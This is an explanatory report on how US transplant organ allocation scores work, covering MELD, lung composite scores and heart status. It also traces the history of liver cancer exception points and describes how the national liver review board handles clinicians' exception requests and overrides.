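# How scoring systems for transplant organs handle clinician overrides and exceptions

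## How donated organs are ranked, and where clinicians can intervene

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which patient on a waiting list receives an organ from a deceased donor. Demand far exceeds supply. US surgeons performed 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about half of them kidneys and a quarter livers, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. More than 100,000 people were on the national waiting list in May 2025, and on average 13 people die each day while waiting.

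In most countries with large transplant systems, a computer ranks patients for each donated organ by applying a published formula or set of rules to their medical data. Clinicians supply the data, request extra priority for patients whose scores seem too low, refuse organs on a patient's behalf, and sometimes give an organ to someone well down the list. An override is any human decision that changes who would have received an organ based on the score alone. US rules protect some overrides, such as refusing an organ, and prohibit others.

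### Who does what in the United States

A transplant program is the team at a hospital that transplants one type of organ. It assesses patients, registers them on the national list, accepts or refuses organs for them and performs the surgery. Programs have wide discretion over whom they register. National policy does not require them to use particular criteria or a particular selection process, according to Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025). Patients can receive a score only if a program registers them.

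Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) approach donors' families, recover the organs, offer them to transplant programs and arrange delivery. There are 55 OPOs, all nonprofits, each with its own territory.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created in 1984, connects the two. It maintains the waiting list and the matching software, and its board and committees write the allocation policies. Every OPO and transplant hospital must belong to it. A nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran almost all of this from 1986 until recently, when the government began dividing the work among several contractors. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the network.

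OPTN allocation policies become enforceable as federal regulation only if the HHS Secretary approves and publishes them. The Congressional Research Service found in early 2025 that the current policies had not gone through that step, so HRSA regarded them as voluntary. Members still agree to follow them when they join. The OPTN can put a member on probation, declare it "not in good standing," or recommend that HHS end its participation in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs.

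### One liver, from donor to recipient

A hospital refers a potential donor to the OPO for its area. OPO staff review the donor's condition and history, since a recent cancer or certain infections would rule out donation. They also seek the family's consent. They then enter the donor's blood type, the hospital's location and other details into the matching system.

The system returns a match run, the ranked list of eligible patients for this liver. Under OPTN policy (2024), it removes patients who are medically incompatible with the donor and ranks the rest by the liver allocation rules. According to HRSA's *Current policy & guidance*, the most urgent patients at transplant programs within a certain distance of the donor hospital generally come first, though the exact order also depends on the donor's age and manner of death.

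A patient therefore has no fixed place in a national queue. The same person may be second for a liver from a nearby hospital and fortieth for one from farther away. Some patients do not have a fixed score either. Many patients with an exception, meaning approved extra priority, receive a score set relative to the median liver urgency score (MELD) at transplant, or MMaT, for the area around the donor hospital. Their score is typically the MMaT minus 3 points. According to HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*, nobody knows such a patient's score until the match is run for an individual donor.

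The OPO first offers the liver to the program whose patient ranks highest. That program generally has one hour to review the donor information and provisionally accept or refuse. If it refuses or does not reply, the OPO makes an offer to the program with the next patient, which has 30 minutes. After an acceptance, the OPO can line up backup offers to patients lower on the list in case the program later declines. GAO reports that an OPTN task force found that delayed or lost deliveries had led programs to decline organs they had already accepted. A surgical team separate from the donor's doctors recovers the liver, and the OPO gets it to the recipient's hospital. The transplanting surgeon makes the final decision on whether it suits the patient.

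### Why formulas replaced waiting time and bedside categories

Anyone can check how long a patient has waited, but ranking by waiting time favors patients who joined the list early, regardless of how sick they are, and both patients and doctors can influence when a patient joins. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces how American liver allocation moved away from this rule. The early system ranked patients by waiting time and level of care, with patients in intensive care ahead of those on ordinary wards and those at home, so a hospital could raise a patient's priority by moving the patient into intensive care. In 1996 the network adopted the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which gives 1 to 3 points for each of five signs of liver disease, so totals range only from 5 to 15. Three of the signs are measured by blood tests, while the other two, fluid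 in the abdomen and mental confusion, require a clinician's judgment.

Organs left the local area only if no local patient could use them, so waits depended heavily on where patients were listed. In the late 1990s, the median wait for a liver among patients with blood type O was 511 days in New York City and 56 days in bordering northern New Jersey, according to Relias Media's *Organ allocation rules put geography ahead of need*. In the Federal Register (1998), HHS argued for change because some less urgent patients were receiving transplants before patients in greater need, and the criteria for listing patients and grading their condition varied between centers. About 4,000 people had died waiting for transplants in 1996.

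The regulation that followed was known as the Final Rule. UNOS's president told Congress that it would cause more deaths, lengthen waits and force small and medium-sized transplant centers to close. Congress delayed it twice. HHS then amended it to make clear that it did not require single national lists, and limited the Secretary's role in policymaking to review after the fact. The rule took effect in March 2000.

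Its allocation criteria are in section 121.8, eCFR's *Allocation of organs*. Priority rankings must rest, "to the extent possible," on objective and measurable medical criteria and run from most to least urgent. If a policy uses categories, it must have enough to separate patients whose urgency differs substantially. A patient's place of residence or listing may not determine allocation, except where sound medical judgment, the best use of organs, the avoidance of waste or a few similar aims require it. Distance remains a factor in every US ranking because this exception allows it.

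The rule also requires allocation policies to be based on "sound medical judgment," but this does not give doctors a general license to depart from the ranking. The section provides for discretion in individual cases by requiring policies to preserve a program's ability to decline an offer. It also calls for prospective and retrospective reviews of how programs apply the policies to their own patients, and for data on patients whose urgency was misclassified.

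There is reasonable evidence that the move to formulas saved lives on the waiting list. Germany had given equal weight to waiting time and the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score when allocating livers. Over the years waiting time came to dominate, so patients who deteriorated suddenly often died without an offer. Germany and several neighboring countries adopted MELD in December 2006. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* (Quante, Benckert and colleagues, 2012) reports that one-year waiting-list mortality in the region was 20% in 2002–2005 and 10% in 2007. Mortality also fell among Americans waiting for lungs, where a score replaced a system based on accrued time in 2005. It dropped by 31% between 2004 and 2007, according to figures that Dale and colleagues cite.

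These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the German gains may have come with lower survival after transplant. At one center, 90-day survival after transplant fell from 88.6% to 79.6%, although it held steady at about 90% in Quante and colleagues' own hospital in Leipzig. German donors were also getting older over the period, so it is hard to say how much of any decline was due to sending livers to sicker patients.

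### The MELD formula

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease began as a tool for something else. In 2000 researchers published a formula to predict death within three months among patients with cirrhosis who were undergoing a shunt procedure. It combined three blood tests with a term for the cause of the cirrhosis. The version that the OPTN adopted for allocation in 2002 multiplies the original coefficients by ten and turns the last term into a constant, the same for everyone:

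MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per deciliter. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, creatinine is a waste product that rises when the kidneys fail, and INR measures how slowly blood clots. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant.

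For a patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5, the bilirubin term is 3.78 × 1.10, or 4.15. The INR term is 11.2 × 0.59, or 6.58, and the creatinine term is 9.57 × 0.41, or 3.88. Adding the constant gives a total of about 21.

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling bilirubin adds 2.6 points, doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling INR adds 7.8, whatever the starting value. Worsening kidney function can therefore move a patient much further up the liver list than a proportionate rise in bilirubin. The formula does not estimate how long the patient would live after a transplant.

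MELD 3.0 has been in force since July 13, 2023, according to HRSA's *Policies*. It keeps the three blood tests but changes their weights, and it adds sodium, albumin and 1.33 points for female patients. It also has interaction terms, so that low albumin, for example, counts for less when creatinine is high.

### Scores, categories and composites

MELD is effectively a continuous score, so small changes in a patient's blood test results produce small changes in priority. US adults waiting for a heart are instead grouped into six levels of urgency, from status 1 (the most urgent) to status 6, and qualifying for the upper levels depends heavily on treatment. Status 1 has criteria for patients on VA ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, and status 2 has criteria for patients with a balloon pump in the aorta. Two patients can have the same status even if one barely qualifies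 and the other is close to death, while moving up one status can put a patient ahead of everyone in the level they left.

Lung allocation has used a third design, the composite allocation score (CAS), since March 2023. It adds up points for several goals, to a maximum of 100. Strength on one factor can offset weakness on another, whereas in a sequential system a single factor, such as distance, can put a patient behind others regardless of everything else. The weights are partly a matter of values. According to Valapour, the OPTN used several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers priorities from the choices people make, to help set them. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the current weights, which date from May 2026, alongside the earlier ones.

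| Part of the lung score | Maximum points before May 2026 | Maximum points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list (one year) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after transplant (five years) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match harder (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access (children, people who once donated an organ) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

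Waiting time is still the main factor in ranking patients for kidneys. The Final Rule allows other approaches to ranking when life-sustaining technology is available, and dialysis can keep many patients with kidney failure alive for years. The main departure from waiting time is for the kidneys least likely to fail. A kidney donor index estimates this risk, and the 20% of kidneys with the lowest risk go preferentially to the patients with the longest predicted survival, based on age, diabetes, previous transplants and years on dialysis.

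### Where people can change the result

Moving one patient up the list moves at least one other patient down. Suppose five patients are eligible for a liver, with scores of 30, 26, 24, 21 and 18, and the last of them receives an exception score of 25. That patient is now third, and the patients at 24 and 21 each drop a place. If the programs treating the first two patients refuse the liver, it goes to the patient with the exception instead of the patient at 24, who keeps waiting. This tradeoff is only partly avoided when the organ would otherwise have gone unused. Using it adds a transplant, although the patients higher on the list still miss out on that organ.

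Clinicians can first intervene through the data used to calculate the score. A transplant program orders the tests, chooses the treatment and enters the results. If a new blood test for the patient in the worked example shows a creatinine of 2.0 instead of 1.5, the 2002 score rises from 21 to 24. The score should rise if the kidneys really are getting worse. The new score counts in every match run until the program updates it, and each patient with a score in between loses a place.

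Some patients are sicker than their blood tests suggest; a person with liver cancer, for example, may have near-normal results while the tumor grows. The formula is also imperfect at predicting the deaths it aims to predict. In a test on US candidates from 2016 to 2018 that Dale and colleagues cite, MELD 3.0 had a c-statistic of 0.869, which means that, given one patient who died within 90 days and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 87% of the time. For patients the formula underrates, the program can request an exception, which helps the patient but disadvantages everyone that patient overtakes. Some requests qualify under standardized criteria in the policy, and others go to a review board of transplant clinicians from other hospitals. If the national liver board fails to decide within 21 days, the candidate gets the score the program asked for.

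A transplant program can also refuse an offered organ if it judges that a liver is too old or too damaged for its patient, or that the patient is too ill that day for surgery. The patient stays on the list but loses this organ, which can then be offered to the next patient. A long run of refusals may leave the organ unusable for anyone, because it can be transplanted only within a limited time.

An OPO or a transplant program can also depart from the match run in a way that policy does not allow, which is called allocation out of sequence. The usual justification is that the organ may become unusable before the OPO has worked through the list. The Final Rule has a clause on wastage, but The Alliance, an organization for donation professionals, reminds OPOs that only transplant programs may invoke it. Out-of-sequence allocation skips every patient between the top of the remaining list and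 the eventual recipient, without giving those patients' programs the chance to accept the organ. In 2024, 19% of US organ allocations were out of sequence, according to an OPTN figure that GAO quotes.

Finally, clinicians can challenge a decision or the rules behind it. A program that loses an exception request can appeal, and a successful appeal has the same effect as an exception granted at the outset. OPTN committees draft policies and the board adopts them, normally after public comment. Anyone can send the HHS Secretary a formal criticism of a policy. A policy change can reorder the entire list overnight, even if no patient's condition has changed.

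For example, the lung revision of May 2026 could reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose one has 40 of the 90 points unrelated to distance under the old weights but is too far from the donor to earn any distance points. The other has only 28 but is close enough to earn all 10 distance points. The distant, higher-need candidate leads by 40 to 38. Under the new weights, their scores are about 37.8 and 41.4, so the nearer candidate gets the lungs. Exceptions already in place remained in effect, with their points reduced in proportion.

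HRSA justified the change by citing a rise in out-of-sequence allocation that correlated with the introduction of the composite score in 2023. Shorter distances should make the list easier to follow, though the agency does not expect them to fully solve the problem. Directors of lung programs in California and Washington State objected that the change conflicted with the Final Rule's limits on geography and that it went ahead despite opposition from the OPTN's own lung committee. The board had used its emergency powers, and according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026), public comment was open until July 3, eight weeks after the new scores took effect.

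## How much extra priority liver cancer patients should get

Most exceptions on the US liver list go to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer. These exceptions accounted for about 15% of registrations between mid-2020 and mid-2024, compared with 3% for all other exceptions combined, according to Schumacher's *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report* (2025), an analysis for the OPTN's liver committee. Because so many patients have them, even a small change in the extra priority they give reorders much of the list. The OPTN has changed that priority at least five times since 2002, usually to reduce it.

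### Why MELD underrates liver cancer

Many patients with liver cancer have livers that still work fairly well, so their MELD scores are low. At the transplant program in Halifax, Nova Scotia, the median calculated MELD between 2015 and 2020 was 10 for patients with liver cancer and 21 for everyone else, as Pouramin, Allen and colleagues (2024) report in *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. A patient with a score of 10 would rarely get an offer of a liver.

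The main danger for these patients is that the tumor will grow until a transplant can no longer cure them. A transplant removes the tumor along with the diseased liver around it. Cancer returns within five years in about 10% of recipients, compared with 50% to 60% of patients whose doctors cut out or destroy the tumor but leave the rest of the liver (Prejac, Kekez and colleagues, 2026, *Shrinking Giants*). But a transplant can't remove cancer that has already spread beyond the liver. In the early years of transplants for liver cancer, only 20% to 40% of recipients lived five years (Ruch, Wagler and colleagues, 2022, *Hepatocellular Carcinoma, Alpha Fetoprotein, and Liver Allocation for Transplantation*).

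Transplant results for liver cancer improved when surgeons selected patients with small tumors. In 1996 Mazzaferro and colleagues published the limits now known as the Milan criteria: one tumor up to 5 cm, or up to three tumors up to 3 cm each, with no invasion of major blood vessels and no spread beyond the liver. In their study, 75% of such patients were alive four years after transplant. A patient whose tumor outgrows these limits can lose the chance of a cure even though their MELD score hardly changes.

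The current US standard criteria are close to the Milan criteria. A patient must have one tumor of 2 to 5 cm, or two or three of 1 to 3 cm, according to *Transforming Liver Cancer Therapy*. The blood level of alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that many liver tumors release, must be no higher than 1,000 nanograms per milliliter. Patients with somewhat larger tumors can qualify if treatment shrinks the tumors into this range, and patients above the AFP limit can qualify if treatment brings the level below 500. The OPTN automatically approves requests that meet the standard criteria (UPMC, 2026).

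Scans do not always show accurately who meets these limits. In a Toronto study that Ruch and colleagues cite, imaging understated the extent of the cancer in 30% of patients classed as within the Milan criteria.

Policymakers set the exception score by estimating how likely a patient is to drop out, meaning to die or become ineligible while waiting, and then awarding the MELD score that carries a similar risk of death. *Current Treatment Approaches to HCC with a Special Consideration to Transplantation* gives the example of a 22-point award, which represented a 15% risk of dying within three months. The accuracy of the score depends on the dropout estimate, and the early estimates were too high.

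### Fixed scores that rose automatically

| In force from | Exception score for tumors of at least 2 cm within the limits | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | 29 (24 for a single tumor under 2 cm) | Rose every three months |
| February 2003 | 24 (20 for a single tumor under 2 cm) | Rose every three months |
| 2004–2005 | 22 (no award for a single tumor under 2 cm) | Rose every three months |
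| October 2015 | 28, after six months at the calculated MELD | Rose every three months to a maximum of 34 |
| May 2019 | MMaT minus 3, after six months at the calculated MELD | Moves only when the median moves |

The first awards of extra priority moved liver cancer patients to the front of the waiting list. Their share of transplants rose from 8.8% in a six-month period of 2001 to 21.7% in the same months of 2002, according to slides posted by PSC Partners, a patient organization. Ruch and colleagues report that 86% of patients with the smallest tumors and 91% of those in the next stage received a liver within three months of listing.

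The OPTN reduced liver cancer patients' extra priority after a year, but the change in their transplant rate was not statistically significant. They received 1.44 transplants per person-year of waiting in the year before the cut and 1.53 in the year after. In 2004 the OPTN stopped giving extra priority to patients with a single tumor under 2 cm, because there was no evidence that they faced an increased risk of dropping off the waiting list.

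The automatic increases remained. They were meant to reflect the growing danger as a patient waited, but they depended on time, not tumor growth. A patient whose tumor had stopped growing after treatment gained points on the same schedule as one whose tumor was advancing toward the limit. To address part of this problem, OPTN's *Proposal to Allow Transplant Centers to Place Liver Candidates with HCC Exceptions on Hold* would have let programs inactivate stable patients, who would keep their accumulated points, and reactivate them if the tumor grew.

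Over the same period, the number of candidates with an exception of any kind rose from 445 in 2004 (2.9% of the list) to 2,318 in 2014 (15.9%). According to HealthDay's *Proportion of MELD Exceptions Up From 2002 to 2010*, Massie and colleagues followed 88,981 adult candidates from 2002 to 2010 and found that, from April 2005, patients with exceptions were less likely to die on the waiting list than those without. Exceptions are supposed to equalize that risk, so the lower death rate suggests that exceptions gave patients too much priority.

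Europe had a similar imbalance. Eurotransplant allocates organs across eight countries. In some of them, the award for liver cancer starts at the score for a 15% risk of death within 90 days and adds 10 percentage points of risk every 90 days, according to *Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. In a 2017 study that Prejac and colleagues cite, 22.6% of Eurotransplant patients with a standard liver cancer exception died or became too sick for a transplant, compared with 34.3% of patients without an exception. This comparison cannot show how many more cancer patients would have died or become too sick with a smaller award.

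### The six-month delay

From October 8, 2015, US patients with liver cancer had to wait six months at their calculated MELD score before their exception score applied. The delay reduced their advantage and gave doctors time to see how a tumor behaved. An aggressive cancer may exceed the limits for transplant within six months, and such a cancer might well have returned after the operation. Some of the extra dropout under this rule was therefore intended, although these patients lost their chance of a new liver.

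Researchers had simulated several delays using the 28,053 candidates who joined the list in 2010, 9.9% of whom had a liver cancer exception. Under the existing rule, cancer patients received 108.7 transplants per 100 person-years and other patients received 30.1. With a six-month delay followed by a score of 28, the design the OPTN later chose, the rates were 44.2 and 33.9. The cancer patients' rate fell by more than half, while the rate for other patients rose by about an eighth, because there were many more of them to share the freed livers.

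Liver cancer patients waited longer for transplants after the change took effect. *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time* (Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann, 2020) compared 6,562 candidates from before the change with 2,345 from after it. Among those who received a transplant, the share who got it within six months of listing fell from 42% to 6.3%. The median time from exception request to transplant rose from 169 to 259 days, and by more than 120 days in four regions where waits had been short. Use of recommended treatments also improved.

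Doctors used the extra time to treat the tumors. The share of recipients whose last exception request showed no visible tumor rose from 36% before the change to 58.1% after it. Pathologists found at least one completely dead tumor in 23.9% of the removed livers they examined, up from 18.4%. Durkin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the cancer returned, but their median follow-up for the later group was only a year.

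Evidence on dropout is mixed. Durkin and colleagues cite a study by Ishaque and colleagues that found fewer transplants and more deaths or dropouts among cancer patients after 2015. *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant After 6-Month Wait* reports little change in one-year dropout, from 24% to 23% among Black patients and from 16% to 17% among Asian patients. Among patients without liver cancer, dropout fell, and more of those who left the list did so because they received a transplant.

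### From fixed points to a local benchmark

How much priority a score of 28 gave a liver cancer patient depended on the region. *Fair is fair* (Parent and Caplan, 2017) reports that the median MELD score at transplant was 23 in some regions, including Kentucky and Tennessee, and above 30 in others, including New York and California. A cancer patient with a score of 28 was therefore five points above the median recipient in Tennessee, but in New York was still below the median and needed more points.

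The value of a fixed award also changes over time. If other patients' scores at transplant rise, 28 points give a cancer patient less priority, and the automatic increases made up for this by adding more points. But each liver that went to a patient who had received these increases left someone else waiting, often until that person was sicker and had a higher score. The score needed for a transplant could therefore rise even if people joining the list were no sicker than before. Parent and Caplan describe evidence of such inflation through exception points, with liver cancer as the most prominent example.

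OPTN (2019) replaced the fixed award with a formula tied to the median MELD at transplant (MMaT). Since May 2019, a patient who meets the standard criteria has received the local MMaT minus 3 points after the six-month wait. If the median is 28, the exception score is 25, and it stays at 25 as long as the median doesn't change and the patient still qualifies. If the median rises to 30, the score becomes 27. Under the 2015 rule, the same patient would have received 28 points at six months and reached the cap of 34 by eighteen months.

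The OPTN originally calculated the median for the area around the patient's transplant program. Neighboring programs could have different medians, so two equally urgent patients could have different scores. Since June 28, 2022, the OPTN has used the area around the donor hospital, so every standard liver cancer exception in a match run for an adult donor liver starts from the same median.

Tying exception scores to the median score at transplant prevents inflation only if the exceptions don't affect the median. The pre-2022 definition that Schumacher describes excluded some transplants, such as those from living donors, but included recipients with exceptions. Standard cancer exceptions were set three points below the median. Suppose five patients without exceptions receive livers at scores of 24, 27, 28, 31 and 35, giving a median of 28. If two cancer patients who received livers at 25 also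 count, the median falls to 27 and the next exception score is 24. If the two exception patients had scores of 32 instead, the median would rise to 31 and the next exception score would be 28. Standard cancer exceptions therefore lower the median slightly, while higher exception scores for other conditions can raise it. Exceptions may also raise the median indirectly, because patients passed over for a liver may be sicker when they receive one.

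### What happened after 2019

Pouramin and colleagues cite two studies of national US data that found the new formula made dropout roughly equal among patients with and without liver cancer. In one, dropout fell among patients without cancer. In the other, cancer patients' dropout stayed stable, while their one-year transplant rate fell to match other patients' rate.

In March 2020, the Halifax program replaced a flat 22 points with MMaT minus 3 and a three-month wait. Pouramin and colleagues reviewed 266 patients listed there between 2015 and 2023. After the change, one-year dropout among patients without liver cancer fell from 27.1% to 12.5%, and the share who received a transplant within a year rose from 56.3% to 73.4%. The transplant rate for liver cancer patients barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.0%. Their dropout rate went from 8.5% to 11.4%, with four patients dropping out in each period.

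Some patients appeared to gain at nobody's expense, which reordering a list cannot easily achieve. More livers per patient must explain at least part of the improvement, since the share of patients in the two groups combined who received a liver within a year rose from about 64% before the change to 76% afterward. Pouramin and colleagues found that dropout fell by 18.6 percentage points more among patients without cancer than among those with it, but the confidence interval ran from 37.8 points more to 0.5 points less. The study was also too small to rule out considerable harm to cancer patients.

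Schumacher's figures give a much larger and more recent picture. Between June 2022 and June 2024, US patients with and without exceptions left the list because of death or severe illness at almost the same rate:

| Group | Deaths or removals for being too sick, per 100 person-years | Transplants per 100 active person-years |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 17.9 | 131.5 |
| Liver cancer exception | 17.8 | 97.4 |
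| Other exception | 17.5 | 177.8 |

If the aim is equal risk at any given time on the list, the liver cancer award now looks about right. But cancer patients receive transplants more slowly, so they face that risk for longer. In Schumacher's counts, 674 patients with a liver cancer exception died or became too sick, and 2,819 received a transplant. Among patients who left the list in one of these two ways, 19% of those with a liver cancer exception did so without a liver, compared with 15% of those without an exception. By this measure, cancer patients' former advantage has become a modest disadvantage, though this is a national average, and results differ by place and patient.

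Other studies suggest that the disadvantage is concentrated in regions with long waits and among cancer patients whose livers are also failing. One of the national studies that Pouramin and colleagues cite found that dropout among cancer patients did rise in long-wait regions. Tumors have more time to grow there, and patients can no longer gain points while they wait. Ayyala-Somayajula, Dodge and colleagues (2024) cite similar findings for these regions and for cancer patients with failing livers.

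A study of 56,596 US candidates listed from October 2015 to December 2021 tested whether cancer patients fared worse at programs that did many transplants for alcohol-related liver disease. Some patients with that disease join the list with a MELD of 30 or more and immediately rank above anyone at MMaT minus 3, the score cancer patients get under the new formula. Under that formula, 19% of cancer patients at these programs died or deteriorated too far for a transplant within 18 months, compared with 15% at programs that did few such transplants, and 53% received a liver, compared with 57%. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Patients with neither liver cancer nor alcohol-related disease also had fewer transplants at the high-volume programs, so competition from very sick patients probably explains some of the gap, regardless of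 the exception formula.

Waiting longer could also affect survival after the operation. Pouramin and colleagues cite a national study that found slightly higher mortality among cancer patients who received transplants under the new formula. Infections were the main cause, and cancer recurrence did not explain the increase.

### One score for very different tumors

The formula gives every patient who meets the standard criteria the same award, even though their risks differ widely. A study by Mehta and colleagues, cited by Pouramin and colleagues, found that only 1.6% of low-risk patients who had responded well to treatment dropped out within two years. These patients could safely wait longer than an award of MMaT minus 3 implies.

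Yeh, Akan and colleagues, in *Proposal for HCC Exception Points to Match Drop Out Risk*, estimated patients' 90-day dropout risk from the total size of their tumors. The risk was 8% for totals below 2 cm, 12% for 2 to 4 cm and 19% for 4 to 6 cm, and they proposed corresponding scores of 20, 21 and 23. In their simulation, these scores increased the total benefit from transplants by about 9% compared with the 2015 rule. The share of cancer patients who received a liver fell from 56% to 43%, and their dropout rate rose from 29% to 34%. Among other patients, the share who received a liver rose from 41% to 45%, and the dropout rate fell from 25% to 22%.

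Ruch and colleagues would also consider AFP and how it changes with treatment. But the tumors most likely to outgrow the limits are often the most likely to return after a transplant. In a study they cite of more than 6,000 patients within the Milan criteria, five-year survival was 74% for patients with an AFP below 15 and 57.4% for those above 65. A high AFP is therefore a reason both to transplant a patient sooner, before the tumor spreads, and to give the liver to someone else who is likely to live longer with it. MELD measures only the risk of dying without a transplant, so an exception score on the same scale provides no basis for deciding which reason should count for more.

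## Who reviews exception requests for livers and lungs

In the United States, liver and lung exception requests that require judgment go to a review board of transplant clinicians from other hospitals, who decide before the patient's priority changes. For example, they may have to decide whether a patient with repeated bile duct infections is in more danger than a MELD score of 18 indicates, and how many points would make up the difference. A request that meets the standard criteria for liver cancer needs no human approval. Adult heart patients get the requested status as soon as the program applies, before review, as *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* describes.

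### Eleven regional liver boards

Until May 2019, each of the OPTN's 11 regions had its own liver review board. OPTN's *Liver Regional Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2009) required at least three physicians on each board and gave every active liver program in the region a chance to send one. Most regions also wrote their own criteria for exceptions, known as regional agreements. OPTN (2017) argued for a national board and noted a theory that these agreements helped explain why regions with similar patients and organ supplies handled exceptions differently.

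Under the rule that OPTN (2017) replaced, a physician could also overrule a regional board. If the board had not approved a request within 21 days, the physician could hold a conference call with its members and then register the patient at the requested score anyway. The national liver committee could refer such cases to the OPTN's membership committee for action.

In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues measured how differently the boards treated similar patients. They obtained 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008, most of them for conditions with no national criteria, and followed the patients until mid-2013. They coded each application by diagnosis and compared the boards' decisions on 3,161 applications from 3,060 patients.

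One region denied no requests, while another denied 45.3%. The gap was wider for some diagnoses. Among the regions that denied any requests, denial rates ranged from 24.1% to 80% for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) that had stopped responding to treatment, from 6.1% to 48.5% for infections of the bile ducts or blood, and from 8.3% to 75% for bleeding. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for how many diagnoses each application listed.

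Of the patients whose requests succeeded, 82.4% eventually received a transplant, compared with 65.7% of those whose requests failed, and the effect was similar in every region. Denied patients were also about a third more likely to die while waiting. They would be expected to die less often if the boards had been turning down the patients in least danger, although some approved patients who were deteriorating probably got a liver before they could die on the list.

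The regions may have received different cases. Patients with the same diagnosis can differ in severity, and programs in a strict region may have stopped submitting weak requests, which would make the region look less strict than it was. Still, differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain a range of 24% to 80% for one diagnosis. A 2013 study cited by Gish and colleagues also found substantial differences in success rates between centers in the same region, whose requests went to the same board.

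### How the national liver board decides

The OPTN replaced the regional boards with a single National Liver Review Board on May 14, 2019. Its three specialty boards cover adults with liver cancer, adults with other diagnoses, and children. Every active liver program may appoint a clinician and an alternate to each adult board, and programs that treat children may do the same for the pediatric board.

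OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020) set out the procedure, which the OPTN updated in July 2025. Under the 2020 guidelines, a request went through up to five stages:

1. The system checked whether the patient met every criterion in policy for the diagnosis and whether the program accepted the score that policy assigned. If so, it approved the request without review.
2. Otherwise, the system sent the request to five randomly chosen members of the relevant board. Each had seven days to vote, after which the system passed the case to someone else. Approval took four votes out of five, so two reviewers could block a request.
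3. After a denial, the program could read the reviewers' comments and appeal to the same five people. It again needed four votes.
4. A second appeal went to a conference call of the Appeals Review Team, a group of nine board members who served for a month. At least five had to take part, and approval took a majority plus one. The program could send someone to argue the patient's case. If fewer than five members turned up on two occasions, the request succeeded automatically.
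5. The last appeal went to the OPTN's liver committee, which decided by simple majority.

Patients could not appeal on their own behalf. If the board misses its 21-day deadline, the program gets the score it asked for. OPTN (2021) calls that score "assigned" and uses "approved" only for requests that met the standard criteria or won a vote.

By December 2025, nine diagnoses had criteria for automatic approval, according to UPMC. They include liver cancer, some bile duct cancers, clots in the liver's main artery and two lung complications of liver disease. For most other conditions, reviewers rely on guidance documents, which lack the force of policy. The OPTN has kept making this guidance more specific. Its *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* proposed a recommended score for every diagnosis in the adult guidance, and its *Review of National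 Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposed a route to an exception for liver cancer patients treated with immunotherapy.

With random assignment, a patient's address no longer determines who reviews the request, but the outcome still depends partly on which reviewers are drawn. If 60% of a board's members would approve a request, the chance that at least four of five randomly drawn members approve it is only 34%. That chance rises to 74% with 80% support and to 92% with 90% support. Clear guidance reduces the role of chance by bringing reviewers closer to agreement, and automatic approval removes it.

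### Fewer reviews and more denials

*National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compares the last two years of the regional boards with two years of the national one. The totals below include both first requests and the extensions that programs must file every 90 days to keep an exception score.

| | Regional boards (May 2017–May 2019) | National board (February 2020–February 2022) |
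|---|---|---|
| First requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| Extension requests | 15,389 | 12,686 |
| Approved automatically | 6,600 (24%) | 12,030 (53%) |
| Sent to reviewers | 21,280 | 10,649 |
| Approved, of those sent to reviewers | 90% | 80% |
| Denied, of those sent to reviewers | 5% | 17% |
| Score assigned because time ran out | 323 | 8 |
| Median time to a decision | 5.0 days | 3.7 days |

Reviewers' caseload halved, mainly because computers began approving routine requests. Much of the drop came from a September 2020 rule change that automatically approved any liver cancer extension if the patient met the standard extension criteria, even if reviewers had handled the original request. The share of these extensions that needed no review rose from 46% to 90%.

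Automatic approval also lowers the reviewers' approval rate, because it removes the easiest cases. But it cannot explain why denials rose from 1,052 to 1,858 while reviewers saw half as many cases. Either the national board was stricter or programs were sending it weaker requests. *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board* (Noreen, Hirose and colleagues, 2020) found that approval rates had dropped at first and were starting to recover, which would fit with programs learning what the new board would accept.

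The liver cancer board approved 88% of the cases it received, the pediatric board 71% and the board for other adult diagnoses 64%. *National Liver Review Board Enhancements Monitoring* (Howell and Schumacher, 2025) categorizes reviewers' comments on 45 denied requests for polycystic liver disease, in which cysts enlarge the liver. At least one reviewer cited the guidance or criteria in 64% of these cases, up from 45% before the OPTN clarified its guidance in February 2021. The approval rate for first requests also rose, from 58% to 64%, but this was a difference of only 11 approvals.

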